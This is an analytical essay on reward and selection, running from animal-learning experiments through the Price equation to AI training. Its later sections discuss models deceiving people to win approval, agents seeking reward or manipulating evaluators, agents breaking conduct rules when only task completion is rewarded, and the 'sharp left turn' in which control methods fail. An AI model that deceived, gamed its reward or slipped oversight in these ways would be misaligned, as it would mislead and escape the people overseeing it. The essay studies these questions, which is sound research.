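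Defenders of the law can still excuse some failures. Meehl noted that when food fails to strengthen a response, psychologists look for a fault in the task and hardly ever suspect the food. His example was a very hungry cat, which would be almost impossible to train to carry fresh liver across a room and put it in a box. A defender can say that the urge to eat the liver gets in the way. This excuse is acceptable because one can check separately that cats can learn to carry things and that hungry cats eat liver. An excuse that nobody could check would leave the law without empirical content again.

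Meehl admitted that the Strong Law is harder to refute, and thought it would be difficult to design an experiment that did so. In experiments on "latent learning", rats explore a maze without food and make many errors. When the experimenter adds food, the errors drop sharply, which suggests that the rats had been learning the maze all along. Defenders of the Strong Law can accept this result as long as the law doesn't mention amounts or times, because the drop does follow a reinforcer.

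### Reinforcers depend on preferences

The psychologist David Premack doubted that any stimulus is a reinforcer in itself. He proposed that the opportunity to do something reinforces any activity the animal is less inclined to do, and no activity it is more inclined to do. In *Rate Differential Reinforcement in Monkey Manipulation* (1963), he tested this on four Cebus monkeys with free access to food and water. He gave them four things to operate: a lever, a plunger, a small door and a lever that moved horizontally. He first presented each item alone and counted how often each monkey used it. Then he presented the items in pairs, with one locked until the monkey operated the other.

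One monkey, Chicko, used the horizontal lever an average of 543 times in an hour, the door 382 times and the plunger 78 times. When he had to use the plunger to unlock the door, his plunger use rose to 214. When he had to use the horizontal lever to unlock the same door, his lever use fell to 424. The door therefore reinforced plunger use but not lever use, as Premack had predicted.

The results from the other three monkeys support the theory much less strongly. Willy had almost no preferences and showed no reinforcement, which fits the theory but would also fit many other theories. Gimbel used the horizontal lever about three times as often as the plunger, yet when the plunger unlocked the lever, he used the plunger less than before.

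According to Premack, this was apparently the first direct test of Meehl's assumption that reinforcers are trans-situational. Chicko's results count against the Weak Law, but a defender could reply that the law covers only learnable responses and that nothing in the experiment strengthened Chicko's use of the horizontal lever. Eisenberger, Karpman and Trattner (1967) describe an earlier experiment in which Premack avoided this problem. He made the same rats more inclined to run at one time and to drink at another, and each activity reinforced the other when it was the preferred one, so both responses were learnable. But Meehl had always allowed that a reinforcer's power depends on what the animal has been deprived of, so he could accept this result too.

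*Reinforcement in Applied Settings* (Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan, 1991) describes a later experiment in which Timberlake and Wozny reversed which activity, running or eating, reinforced the other in rats, without changing how long the rats went without either. They changed only how much of one activity the rats had to do to get the other. The rats ran more when getting their usual amount of food required extra running, and ate more when getting their usual amount of running required extra eating.

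This result also conflicts with Premack's rule, which depends only on which activity the animal prefers. Timberlake and his colleagues replaced the rule with a condition that takes account of the terms. Let *I*₀ be how much of an activity someone does when free to choose, and *C*₀ how much they do of the activity that serves as the reward. If a schedule demands an amount *I* of the first for each amount *C* of the second, it should strengthen the first when

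*I*/*C* > *I*₀/*C*₀

Suppose a child with a free choice spends 20 minutes colouring and 5 minutes on arithmetic, a ratio of 4. If a teacher demands 10 minutes of colouring for each minute of arithmetic, the child will get only 2 minutes of arithmetic for the usual 20 minutes of colouring. The condition therefore implies that the child will colour more, although colouring is already the favourite activity. If the teacher demands only 2 minutes of colouring per minute of arithmetic, the child will get 10 minutes of arithmetic for the usual colouring, twice what the child would choose, so colouring should decline. In 1980, Konarski and colleagues ran an experiment of the first kind with schoolchildren, who did colour more to get the chance to do arithmetic.

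These experiments refute the Weak Law as a universal claim, which supports Meehl on circularity, because no experiment can refute a tautology. They also meet Postman's demand better than Meehl did. Meehl's psychologist has to see a stimulus strengthen a response before she can predict what that stimulus will do. With the later condition, she can measure what the animal does when left alone and predict reinforcement before any learning. This prediction assumes that the animal's inclinations don't change between the measurement and the test.

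### Whether learning is a selection process

In *Selection by Consequences* (1981), Skinner argued that the law of effect and natural selection are examples of a single kind of causation, which explains the evolution of species, the behaviour of individuals and the development of cultures. He held that it occurs only in living things and the machines they make. Jerry Fodor later used the comparison with Skinner as an argument against Darwin.

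It is hard to define selection so that it covers evolution, the immune system and learning from reward but still excludes other processes. *A general account of selection* (Hull, Langman and Glenn, 2001) defines selection in all three as repeated cycles of replication, variation and interaction with the environment, in which the interaction causes some variants to replicate more than others.

Kingsbury (2008), in *Learning and Selection*, applies a slightly looser version of this definition to several kinds of learning. She begins with a process that the definition excludes, in which waves grind soft rocks into sand sooner than hard ones, so the rocks left on a beach become harder on average. Because rocks don't reproduce, she counts this as sorting rather than selection.

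A pigeon that learns to peck a button for food seems to fit the definition. It starts with many behaviours, and the ones that bring food recur more often. It is less clear whether one peck is a copy of an earlier one. For Kingsbury, a later item is a copy of an earlier one if the earlier one causes it, the two share some properties, and the later one would lack some of these if the earlier one had lacked them. One could object that a lasting state inside the pigeon produces all the pecks, just as bone marrow produces red blood cells that are not copies of each other. Kingsbury replies that a mother's heart doesn't directly produce her child's heart either, yet we still count the two as belonging to one lineage.

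Other kinds of learning don't work by selection. Someone who learns that Paris is the capital of France by reading it has not tried out several beliefs and kept the most successful one. Kingsbury concludes that learning from reward may well be selection, and that some learning by trial and error may be too, but that much human learning is not.

Other writers define selection differently. Heschl (2001), in *Natural selection and metaphors of "selection"*, restricts it to the physical spread or disappearance of organisms and regards learning from reward as internal reorganisation. Baum, in *Behavior and the General Evolutionary Process*, requires only that variants recur at different rates, and treats copying as one kind of recurrence among several. All these writers can agree on what a pigeon does, so no experiment with pigeons would settle which definition is right.

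Kingsbury's contrast between the pigeon and the reader matters for prediction and has a close parallel in AI training. Reinforcement learning, like the pigeon's training, strengthens only what the learner does. When developers train a model to predict existing text, the update raises the probability of whatever word comes next in the text, even if the model would almost never have produced it. The claim that a model can't pick up a trick it never tries may therefore be right about reinforcement learning but wrong about training on existing text.

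### Reward in machine learning

Postman's objection doesn't apply to reinforcement learning of AI models, because developers can run the grader on an action and measure its reward without waiting to see whether the action becomes more common.

As with Premack's monkeys, the effect of a reward depends on the alternatives. In the two-action policy from earlier, the average update depends on the difference between the rewards, *r*₁ − *r*₂. If the first action earns 1 and the second earns 2, a policy that starts at 50% for the first action moves to 44% after one average update with a learning rate of 1. The first action becomes less likely even though it always earns a positive reward. The claim that rewarded actions become more likely is therefore false as stated. Actions become more likely when they earn more than the alternatives. For this simple policy, that follows from the update formula,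 so observing it would only confirm that the code works.

Circularity returns when people explain the behaviour by a motive. Suppose a coding agent reliably writes programs that pass its tests. Someone says it does this because it wants reward and, when asked how they know, answers that it does what earns reward.

Meehl dealt with a similar problem about needs. If one defines a rat's need as whatever internal state makes a stimulus reinforcing, then a rat that learns to press a lever to turn off a light has a need for darkness, and one that learns to press it to hear a click has a need for clicks. Attributing these needs to the rats adds nothing to the fact that the stimuli are reinforcing. Meehl thought needs might well turn out to be the deeper cause, but scientists can only infer them from behaviour.

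### Turner, Ringer and whether models "get" reward

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, attacked the step from reward to motive. He argued that reward shapes a policy and doesn't, in general, become the policy's goal. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. The update strengthens whatever led to the rewarded action, as in the earlier example of the cleaning robot, so it strengthens thoughts about reward only if the agent had such thoughts and they contributed to the action.
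2. Early in training, an agent probably has no concept of reward, so the update strengthens other things, such as the robot's tendency to approach trash.
3. By the time the agent understands reward, it already cares about those other things. It may then avoid a button that delivers reward for nothing, because pressing it would train the agent to press buttons and neglect the trash.

Turner accepted that an agent could come to value reward, but he argued that this wouldn't happen automatically. He didn't expect reward to become the agent's main goal.

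The first step describes how the algorithm works and is compatible with any motive. The prediction comes from the second and third steps, which are assumptions about what an agent thinks and when. These assumptions suit a robot that starts training knowing nothing, but they are less secure for a language model, which has usually read a great deal about reinforcement learning before anyone rewards it.

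Sam Ringer (2022) made a similar argument in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*. He was responding to the common argument that models will deceive people to get more reward, because people reward behaviour they approve of and deception can win approval. Ringer thought this argument depends on a misleading picture of training, in which the model is like a dog that gets a biscuit for sitting. He instead compared reinforcement learning to telling a hundred dogs to sit, breeding from those that do and killing the rest. This eventually produces dogs that sit on command, although no dog ever received a biscuit. Training can likewise change what a model does without the model ever receiving any reward.

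One reader objected that this describes a human brain equally well. At each moment a brain takes in signals, produces output and changes slightly, and the changed brain then does the same. The reader argued that if this counts as "getting" a reward in a person, it should also count in a model, so "selected" and "rewarded" mean the same thing. Another reader replied that a brain carries memories of what it has just done into the next moment, whereas a model's past actions affect its later self only through the grader's score and the update, which pass on much less information.

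The objection is right that calling the process "selection" or "reward" doesn't show whether a model wants reward or is indifferent to it. But the two dogs do differ in fact. The dog with the biscuit can smell it, so its behaviour can come to depend on whether it expects one. Whether a model is in a similar position depends on the set-up. Many models never receive the grader's score as input, but a coding agent that sees its test results as it works has good evidence about its reward.

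Even then, the agent's training record can't show which motive it has. Meehl's method suggests avoiding the circularity by inferring the motive in one situation and using it to predict behaviour in another, as experiments on reward-seeking try to do. If the agent wants reward, it should write different code after learning that the grader now counts lines and ignores the tests. If it believes the grader has changed but keeps writing code that passes the tests, that counts against the claim that it wants reward. Premack's results suggest caution about a single such failure, since the agent might want reward but want working code more.

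## The Price equation as a common description of evolution and gradient descent

Natural selection changes how common each type of organism is, and reinforcement learning changes how probable each action is. In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that describes both kinds of change. Because the equation also fits processes that have nothing in common except that an average changed, the fact that it fits these two does not show that they will have similar results, or that knowledge of evolution can support forecasts about AI training.

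### Deriving the equation

Suppose that a population consists of several types of animal. For each type *i*:

- *q*ᵢ is the type's share of the population now, and *q*ᵢ′ is the share that its offspring make up in the next generation.
- θᵢ is the type's value for some trait, such as leg length, and θᵢ′ is the average value among its offspring.
- *w*ᵢ = *q*ᵢ′/*q*ᵢ is the type's relative fitness, the factor by which its share grew or shrank.

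The average trait is Σ*q*ᵢθᵢ now and Σ*q*ᵢ′θᵢ′ in the next generation. To find the change, subtract the first from the second, then add and subtract Σ*q*ᵢ′θᵢ:

Δθ̄ = Σ(*q*ᵢ′ − *q*ᵢ)θᵢ + Σ*q*ᵢ′(θᵢ′ − θᵢ)

Because *q*ᵢ′ = *w*ᵢ*q*ᵢ, the first sum is the average of (*w*ᵢ − 1)θᵢ over the current population. The average of *w* is 1, since the shares add up to 1 in both generations, so this sum is the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is positive when types with higher trait values tended to grow. The second sum is the average of *w*ᵢ times the change between parents and offspring. Writing E for an average gives the Price equation:

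Δθ̄ = Cov(*w*, θ) + E(*w* Δθ)

The first part is the selection term and the second is the transmission term. Suppose that half the animals have legs 10 cm long and half have legs 12 cm long. The long-legged animals produce 60% of the offspring, so the relative fitnesses are 0.8 for the short-legged animals and 1.2 for the long-legged ones, and the selection term is 0.2 cm. But food is scarce, and the young of both types grow legs 0.2 cm shorter than their parents'. The transmission term is therefore −0.2 cm, which cancels the selection term, and the average leg length stays at 11 cm.

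The derivation uses only definitions and arithmetic, so the equation holds whatever caused the change. It doesn't forecast the next generation, because a biologist calculates *w* from the shares in both generations and knows it only after the change has happened. If she reuses 0.8 and 1.2 to forecast the following generation, she is assuming that conditions will stay the same. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026), which proposes a general formula for selection-like processes, treats the Price equation as "an accounting correspondence" and not as a law of how fitness changes.

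### Frank's extension to learning algorithms

In *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law* (2025), the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank rewrites the Price equation so that it also covers the algorithms that train neural networks. This gives the formula from the first section, Δθ = *Mf* + *b* + ξ.

With a single trait, the force *f* is the slope of the best-fitting straight line of relative fitness *w* against the trait θ, which equals Cov(*w*, θ)/Var(θ). The metric *M* is the variance of the trait, so *Mf* equals Cov(*w*, θ), the selection term. The bias *b* is the transmission term, and ξ is noise that averages zero. In the example of the legs, the variance is 1 and the slope is 0.2, so *Mf* is 0.2 cm. The bias *b* is −0.2 cm.

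A neural network in training is a single set of parameters, not a population. Frank gets from a population to a single set by letting the members of an imagined population become more and more alike. In the limit, the slope of the fitted line becomes the gradient, which is the slope of performance at a single point. *M*, which was a variance, then stands for whatever the algorithm uses to scale the gradient.

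| Process | Metric *M* | Force *f* | Bias *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | How traits vary together in the population | Slope of fitness on each trait | Changes between parents and offspring |
| Gradient descent | A constant, the learning rate | Gradient of performance | None |
| Newton's method | The inverse of the curvature of performance | Gradient of performance | None |
| Adam, a common training algorithm | A separate scale for each parameter, based on recent gradients | Gradient of performance | Momentum carried over from earlier steps |

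An engineer can choose *M*, which a biologist has to measure. If every animal in a population had legs of the same length, *M* would be zero and selection could not lengthen them, however useful longer legs would be.

Frank writes that his law "is not an empirical hypothesis", and no training run could contradict it. Suppose the scaled gradient would have raised a parameter by 2, but the parameter fell by 3. The formula still fits if one attributes the difference of −5 to bias and noise.

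But Frank also explains how the same mathematics can be used to make claims that might be wrong. Any process of change has a starting state, a rule and a final state. The Price equation is purely descriptive because it takes the two states as known and defines the rule as their ratio, *w* = *q*′/*q*, a definition Frank calls tautological. One can instead try to infer from the two states what caused the change, and further evidence may overturn that inference. One can also use a starting state and a rule to predict the final state. Someone who specifies *M*, *f* and *b* before a training step can therefore be wrong about that step, but the bare claim that training on reward selects for reward-seeking specifies none of them.

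A description with no empirical content may still be useful if it lets people in one field borrow results from another. In the replicator equation, one of the simplest models of selection, each type's new share is proportional to its old share times its fitness. In Bayes's rule, the new probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its old probability times the probability it gave to the evidence. These are the same calculation, and Rappeport and Nitzan (2025) use this equivalence in *Fitness and Overfitness* to study whether evolution favours complex organisms. They simulated populations of functions that turn environmental cues into responses, and measured each function's complexity by its number of adjustable parameters.

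In any one generation, the fittest function typically belonged to the most complex class. But a different function was fittest each time, because complex functions could fit the chance details of a single generation. The class that eventually took over was usually the one that matched the environment's complexity.

This result rules out complexity that keeps growing in a simple environment. Rappeport and Nitzan obtained it by assuming that fitness falls with distance from a best response, that noise affects fitness, and that no new variants arise. They also had to choose among several definitions of complexity. The result doesn't follow from the shared equation, which holds for any list of fitnesses. To test the result on real organisms, a biologist would need a way to count the adjustable parameters of an animal and of its environment.

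### When natural selection follows the gradient

A more ambitious claim is that natural selection, under certain conditions, is a kind of stochastic gradient descent. This version of gradient descent estimates the gradient at each step from a random sample of the training data. One set of sufficient conditions is:

1. Each genome has a fixed fitness score, which varies smoothly with the genome.
2. The genome is a list of numbers whose length never changes.
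3. Mutations are equally likely in every direction.
4. Mutations are extremely small.
5. There is one parent at a time, and its two offspring compete to become the next parent.
6. Each offspring inherits from one parent only.

Suppose that one of the offspring is an exact copy of the parent and the other differs by a small mutation *m*. If the gradient of the fitness score is *g*, the mutant's score is higher by about *m*·*g*. Its chance of winning is then about ½ + *k*(*m*·*g*), where *k* measures how strongly the competition responds to a difference in score. To find the average step, multiply each mutation by its chance of winning and take the average. The ½ adds nothing, because mutations in opposite directions cancel out. This leaves

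average step = *k*σ²*g*

where σ² is the variance of the mutations in each direction. On average, therefore, the lineage moves in the direction of the gradient.

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) proved a similar result for neural networks trained by random mutation and selection. As the mutations become very small, this method becomes equivalent to gradient descent with random noise, and the average over many runs matches gradient descent without noise. In simulations, the match also appeared with mutations of ordinary size, in both shallow and deep networks.

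These are mathematical results about what follows if the conditions hold, like the a priori models of sex ratios. It is less clear whether they justify forecasts about training, because the equivalence concerns only the average step. Suppose a genome is a single number, the gradient is 2, and mutations change the number by 0.01 up or down. If the chance of winning follows an S-shaped logistic curve, the mutant wins 50.5% of the time when it is fitter and 49.5% when it is less fit. The average step is 0.00005, but every actual step is -0.01, 0 or 0.01, so chance dominates any single step.

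Chance also works differently in the two processes. In stochastic gradient descent, the noise comes from which training examples are sampled. If each example pushes two parameters either both up or both down, and these pushes cancel over the whole data set, stochastic gradient descent will always move the two parameters together, whereas mutation will move them independently because it favours no direction. If several solutions score equally well, this difference could affect which one the process finds, and a forecast about a model's traits may depend on that.

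One might also object that the equivalence is too easy to obtain. Under the conditions above, only the gradient distinguishes one direction from another, so any method that makes small random changes and favours improvements will follow it on average. Evolution and training would then resemble each other only as much as each resembles any other local search by trial and error. A defender could reply that this is enough for broad conclusions, such as that a process can favour organisms that achieve something without producing organisms that want it. But for a forecast about a particular network, specific evidence about how networks learn would usually outweigh the analogy.

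Real populations also break the conditions. In Fisher's model of sex ratios, the advantage of having sons depends on how many sons other mothers have, so no genome has a fixed fitness score. Animals with two parents violate the sixth condition. A similar result holds for them if we assume that genes eventually mix throughout the population, but this assumption excludes the formation of new species. A population can split and adapt in two directions at once, whereas an ordinary training run produces one network.

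### Three actions and two update rules

Two standard ways of raising reward in machine learning can lead to different forecasts, even for a policy with only three actions. Suppose the policy takes actions A, B and C with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and these actions earn rewards of 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0. The mean reward, *r̄*, is 0.514.

Under the replicator rule, which is the replicator equation in continuous time, the logarithm of each action's probability changes at a rate equal to its reward minus the mean:

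d ln *p*ᵢ/d*t* = *r*ᵢ − *r̄*

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) connects this rule to the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities rather than the parameters.

The ordinary policy gradient works on the parameters directly. Each action has a parameter *z*, called its logit, and the softmax function makes its probability proportional to *e*ᶻ. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) gives the update for REINFORCE, the basic algorithm of this kind. When the model takes an action and receives reward *r*, the logit of that action rises in proportion to *r*(1 − *p*), where *p* is its probability, and the logit of every other action falls in proportion to *r* times that other action's own probability. Averaged over the actions that the model might take, and with a learning rate of 1, this gives

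d*z*ᵢ/d*t* = *p*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)

The extra factor *p*ᵢ slows down learning about rare actions.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Reward | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Replicator rule: rate of change of log-probability | −0.014 | 0.086 | 0.486 |
| Policy gradient: rate of change of logit | −0.0126 | 0.0077 | 0.0049 |

Under the replicator rule, the probability of C, the best action, rises relative to that of B, the second best, from the start. Under the policy gradient, B's logit rises faster than C's, so the probability of C at first falls relative to that of B. Both become more probable, while A becomes less probable.

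The Price equation holds in both cases, with reward as the trait. The transmission term is zero because the rewards are fixed, so the rate of increase in mean reward equals the covariance between an action's growth rate and its reward. Under the replicator rule, an action's growth rate is its reward minus the mean reward, so the covariance equals the variance of reward, 0.0032 per unit of time. Under the policy gradient, mean reward rises at 0.00024 per unit of time, about a thirteenth as fast.

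The gap widens if one simulates the two rules over time. Under the replicator rule, C becomes the most probable action after about 9 units of time, and B never gets above 13%. Under the policy gradient, C keeps losing ground to B until about time 60. B climbs to about 65%, and C doesn't become the most probable action until about time 110. If a developer stopped training at time 90, the model would almost always take the best action under the replicator rule, but would mostly take the second best under the policy gradient. The rewards and the starting policy are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the update rule. One can't predict which result will occur from the claim that training favours whatever scores best.

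*Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) describes the expected updates of the two methods as "nearly identical", which is a fair description of the formulas. The paper shows that the methods differ more when the algorithm learns from sampled actions. The replicator method then has to divide by the probability of the sampled action to remove the factor *p*ᵢ. The model tries C about once in a hundred attempts, so each try counts about a hundred times as much as it otherwise would. This makes the updates more variable, so an actual run may stray far from the averages above.

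The two rules lead to the same endpoint if training follows the averages for long enough. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck et al., 2026) studies a mixture of fixed policies whose weights change by the ordinary policy gradient. It proves that every policy that earns less than the maximum eventually fades out, and that if two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that starts with the larger weight increases its lead. Under the replicator rule, tied policies would keep their original ratio. An experimenter could therefore compare the rules by starting two equally rewarded behaviours at 30% and 10%, and a third, unrewarded one at 60%. If the ratio of the first two stays at three to one, the result supports the replicator rule; if it grows, the result supports the policy gradient.

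In a language model, different behaviours share parameters, so neither formula applies exactly. Barzdukas and colleagues tested whether their idealised mixture still describes a small language model, Google's Gemma 3 1B. They first trained it on examples from two characters. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions labelled "Distribution: A" and refuses the same questions when they are labelled "Distribution: B", and "Bob" does the opposite. After this stage, the model responded as each character about half the time. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers on questions labelled A.

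The mixture model implies that training on A will favour Alice, and therefore her habit of refusing B, even though the questions are the same under both labels. After this training, the trained model answered almost always as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B. Training on B instead made accuracy on A collapse.

If Alice's share doubles, accuracy on A should roughly double too, but in the first measurements it rose by only about half. The researchers traced the shortfall to always taking the model's most probable answer, which exaggerates small initial imbalances between the characters. When the model sampled its answers instead, accuracy rose from 30% to 60% in preliminary runs. This result gives the explanation independent support, because the new measurement could have come out otherwise.

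The prediction was possible because the researchers had built the two policies into the model and knew their shares and rewards before reinforcement learning began. To make a similar prediction for an ordinary language model, researchers would first have to find out which policies it contains and whether training changes their shares or the policies themselves.

### A theorem about agents that are copied

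A selection theorem is a proof that a given selection process favours a certain trait under stated conditions. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) proves one about AI agents that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. For example, an assistant might have to decide whether to send someone a confidential document.

In their model, many copies of an agent form a lineage. In each generation, all the copies face the same situation. A share *f* of them takes the task action, and the rest take the conduct action. The environment then rewards one of the two actions, the same one for every copy. Each copy that took the rewarded action leaves *m* copies, and the others leave none. If the environment rewards the task with probability *p*, the lineage grows by a factor of *mf* with probability *p* and by a factor of *m*(1 − *f*) otherwise. Its long-run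 growth depends on the average logarithm of these factors:

*G*(*f*) = log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*)

Setting the derivative, *p*/*f* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*), to zero gives *f* = *p*. The fastest-growing lineage therefore takes each action as often as the environment rewards it, a pattern known as probability matching.

Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and conduct in the rest. A copy that always takes the task action succeeds 80% of the time, whereas a copy that follows the 80/20 mixture succeeds only 68%. But if every copy always takes the task action, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. A lineage in which 90% of copies take the task action survives, but after 100 generations, one that follows the 80/20 mixture would typically be about 85 times as large.

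Selection can approach this mixture without any agent learning. In a simple example, many lineages each have their own fixed share, and every possible share is equally common at the start. If the environment rewards the task in eight of the first ten generations, the average share across all surviving agents becomes 75%, the same estimate that Bayes's rule gives. With more generations at the same rate of reward, the average approaches 80%. Selection alone could not have produced a lineage near 80% if none had started there.

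The reward frequency *p* is an input to the theorem. Brennan and colleagues assume that it stays fixed in each kind of situation, that generations are independent, and that the agents' actions don't affect which action the environment rewards. This last assumption excludes agents that manipulate their evaluators. The theorem also doesn't specify who gives the rewards or whether they judge well. A tester would have to measure *p* from the evaluators' decisions rather than infer it from the agents' behaviour, just as a biologist has to count wasp mothers rather than infer their number from the sex ratio.

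Knowing *p* is not enough, because the best share also depends on two other assumptions: that a copy leaves nothing if it takes the unrewarded action, and that the environment rewards the same action for every copy. Brennan and colleagues calculate what happens when each is relaxed. With *p* at 80%, their formulas give:

| Conditions | Share of copies that should take the task action |
|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 80% |
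| A copy that wrongly takes the task action still leaves 10% of the usual number | 89% |
| It leaves 20% or more | 100% |
| All copies share one outcome in half of the generations, and each has its own in the rest | 88% |
| They share one outcome in a tenth of the generations | 97% |
| Each copy always has its own outcome | 100% |

A tester would therefore have to measure how often copies have the same outcome and how many further copies the unsuccessful ones leave. The size of the lineage also matters, since a small one can die out by bad luck even with the best mixture.

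These conditions suggest a test in which an experimenter rewards the task 80% of the time in two groups of lineages, drawing one outcome for all copies in the first group and a separate outcome for each copy in the second. The theorem implies that selection will lead agents to do the task 80% of the time in the first group and 100% in the second. Both groups would end at 80% if agents imitated the frequency of reward, and at 100% if selection favoured whatever usually earns reward.

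Brennan and colleagues experimented on small neural networks that learned by gradient updates, with no copying. They trained some networks to predict which action the environment would reward. The version that kept training on its whole history came close to matching the reward frequencies. This is weak evidence for the theorem, because a network that learns to predict frequencies should produce them whether or not selection favours matching. They trained other networks by REINFORCE, and these moved towards always taking the action that earned reward more often.

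The policy-gradient formula leads to the same conclusion. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, an action that succeeds 80% of the time has an average reward of 0.8 and the alternative has 0.2, so the update keeps pushing the policy towards the first action. The Price equation describes both REINFORCE and copying with shared outcomes, even though, with the same reward frequencies, REINFORCE leads to a single action and copying leads to an 80/20 mixture.

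Brennan and colleagues propose a further experiment on a language model. Human evaluators would first reward the model for balancing tasks against rules of conduct, and an automatic scorer would then reward it only for completing tasks. The researchers would measure how quickly the model started to break the rules, and whether it broke them more often when the task was more valuable. This would show how well the earlier training lasts. But the model would again learn by gradient updates, so the experiment would not test the theorem about copying.

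To apply the theorem to AI agents in use, one would have to show that people copy and discard them in roughly the way it requires. Brennan and colleagues give the example of a customer who offers the next job to whichever copy completed the last one. But if different customers judge their own copies independently, the same mathematics implies that selection favours agents that always complete the task, provided that customers reward this more than half the time.

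## Human evolution as a forecast of what training produces

The best-known argument from evolution to AI is an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favours genes that lead to more copies of themselves, whether through an animal's own offspring or through relatives who carry the same genes. Biologists call success by this measure inclusive genetic fitness. Selection for fitness produced humans, but hardly any of them try to maximise it. They want food, sex, friendship and status, and many use contraception to have sex without having children. Likewise, the argument goes, an AI system that developers train on some objective will end up wanting other things, and will pursue them once it has the means.

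Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, devoted a chapter to this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, they use evolution to warn against assuming that selecting for friendly responses will produce friendly AI. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that our ancestors' taste for sugar and fat led them to eat healthily, until people invented fast food and Oreos. Better technology turned a small gap between what people pursued and what was good for them into a large one. Soares expects the helpfulness of today's AI to break down in a similar way.

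### The argument at its strongest

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that every optimisation process repeats what evolution did, and they warn against generic biological analogies. Their case rests on four more specific points:

1. Natural selection acted on what our ancestors did, and many different sets of desires would have led to much the same behaviour.
2. Which desires evolved depended on what genes could easily build. A desire for fitness itself was out of reach, because nobody had the concept.
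3. When people became clever enough to understand fitness, they didn't adopt it as their goal. They used their intelligence to get more of what they already wanted.
4. Technology then gave them options, such as contraception, that separated what they wanted from fitness.

Gradient descent also adjusts a system until its behaviour scores well, regardless of what the system wants. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it differs from natural selection in important ways but argue that the differences offer no comfort. A human genome holds about 750 megabytes and has to specify a whole brain. Genes that make people real friends were a compact way to make them look like good friends, since no genome could hold a complete guide to faking friendship. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly. Llama 3.1 405B,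 Meta's 2024 language model, has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, roughly a thousand times as much as the genome. A network of that size has room for a vast number of separate conversational patterns, so the compact solution is less necessary.

Here the forecast comes from an assumption about inductive bias rather than from the resemblance to evolution. The assumption is that gradient descent favours simple solutions less strongly than natural selection does, and researchers can study it in neural networks without mentioning humans.

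How well the human case supports the conclusion also depends on how the conclusion is worded. If evolution counts as a kind of training, then one person who understands fitness and doesn't care about it proves that training on an objective need not produce a desire for that objective. But one case is little evidence that training will almost never produce such a desire, because that is a claim about frequency. Someone who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would raise their expected failure rate only from 1/2 to 2/3 after seeing one failure. Even that assumes evolution and AI training are samples from the same population, which the critics deny.

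The argument does rule some things out. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that using gradient descent to train agents in simulated hunter-gatherer tribes would not produce recognisable humans. Their argument also makes it very unlikely that a system trained by present methods would keep pursuing its intended objective after gaining the power to reshape the world, but nobody can check this until such a system exists. Our ancestors' healthy diet was no sign that people would avoid Oreos, and in the same way, good behaviour in current models doesn't count against the forecast.

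### Genes, brains and two levels of learning

The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly improve across many fields and the methods that kept it under control stop working. People who expect one often point out that human abilities grew enormously within a tiny part of evolutionary time. Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that AI training lacks the mechanism behind that growth.

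Pope attributes that explosion to a two-level process. Evolution adjusted genes, which set up a brain's learning process and innate rewards, and each brain then learned for a lifetime. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. In most species, nearly all of this learning is lost when the animal dies. Once humans could pass on even a ten-thousandth of it through culture, culture could advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes. AI developers have no comparable source of sudden gains, because they already use most of their computing power to train the model itself and keep what it learns.

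Pope also denies that humans show what happens when a trained system meets new conditions. Someone who grows up with ice cream learns to like it by eating it, so ancient and modern people are the results of two training runs in different environments. The argument from evolution depends on a single system that learned in one environment and then acted in another.

Defenders of the comparison reply that learning within a lifetime also produces unintended desires. For example, a child whose family spends rainy evenings happily around the fire may grow up to like rain. One thought experiment keeps Pope's division into two levels but replaces evolution with an engineer. She designs the human brain's learning algorithm and its rewards, intending people to have high fitness, and then leaves them alone for 100,000 years. When she returns, she finds people who follow fashions, take drugs to suppress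 the hunger she gave them and explore imaginary landscapes in video games. The engineer corresponds to AI programmers, and a human lifetime to a training run.

The thought experiment is a good reply to the view that controlling rewards guarantees control over desires. But the engineer's surprises depend on her being away for a long time while people built a world she had not planned for. Pope lists the lack of supervision among the features of evolution that no sensible developer would copy. So the thought experiment applies best to AI systems that act for long periods without correction. Whether developers will allow that is a separate question.

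The two sides may also differ about human psychology. Steven Byrnes, answering a question CuriousApe11 posed in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), agreed that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm. He contrasted this with the view of the psychologist Steven Pinker and others, who give lifetime learning a smaller role, and he placed Yudkowsky and Soares closer to that view. If genes specify our desires fairly directly, evolution is more like gradient descent than Pope allows. Psychologists could gather evidence on how directly genes specify desires without training any AI.

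Pope lists eight methods for steering models, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, and eleven advances in capability, such as better rules for choosing a model's size. He expects that none of the advances will badly disrupt any of the methods. This forecast could fail for any of the 88 pairs, and he suggests that researchers pick pairs at random and test them. He makes an exception for methods that depend on a model's internal structure.

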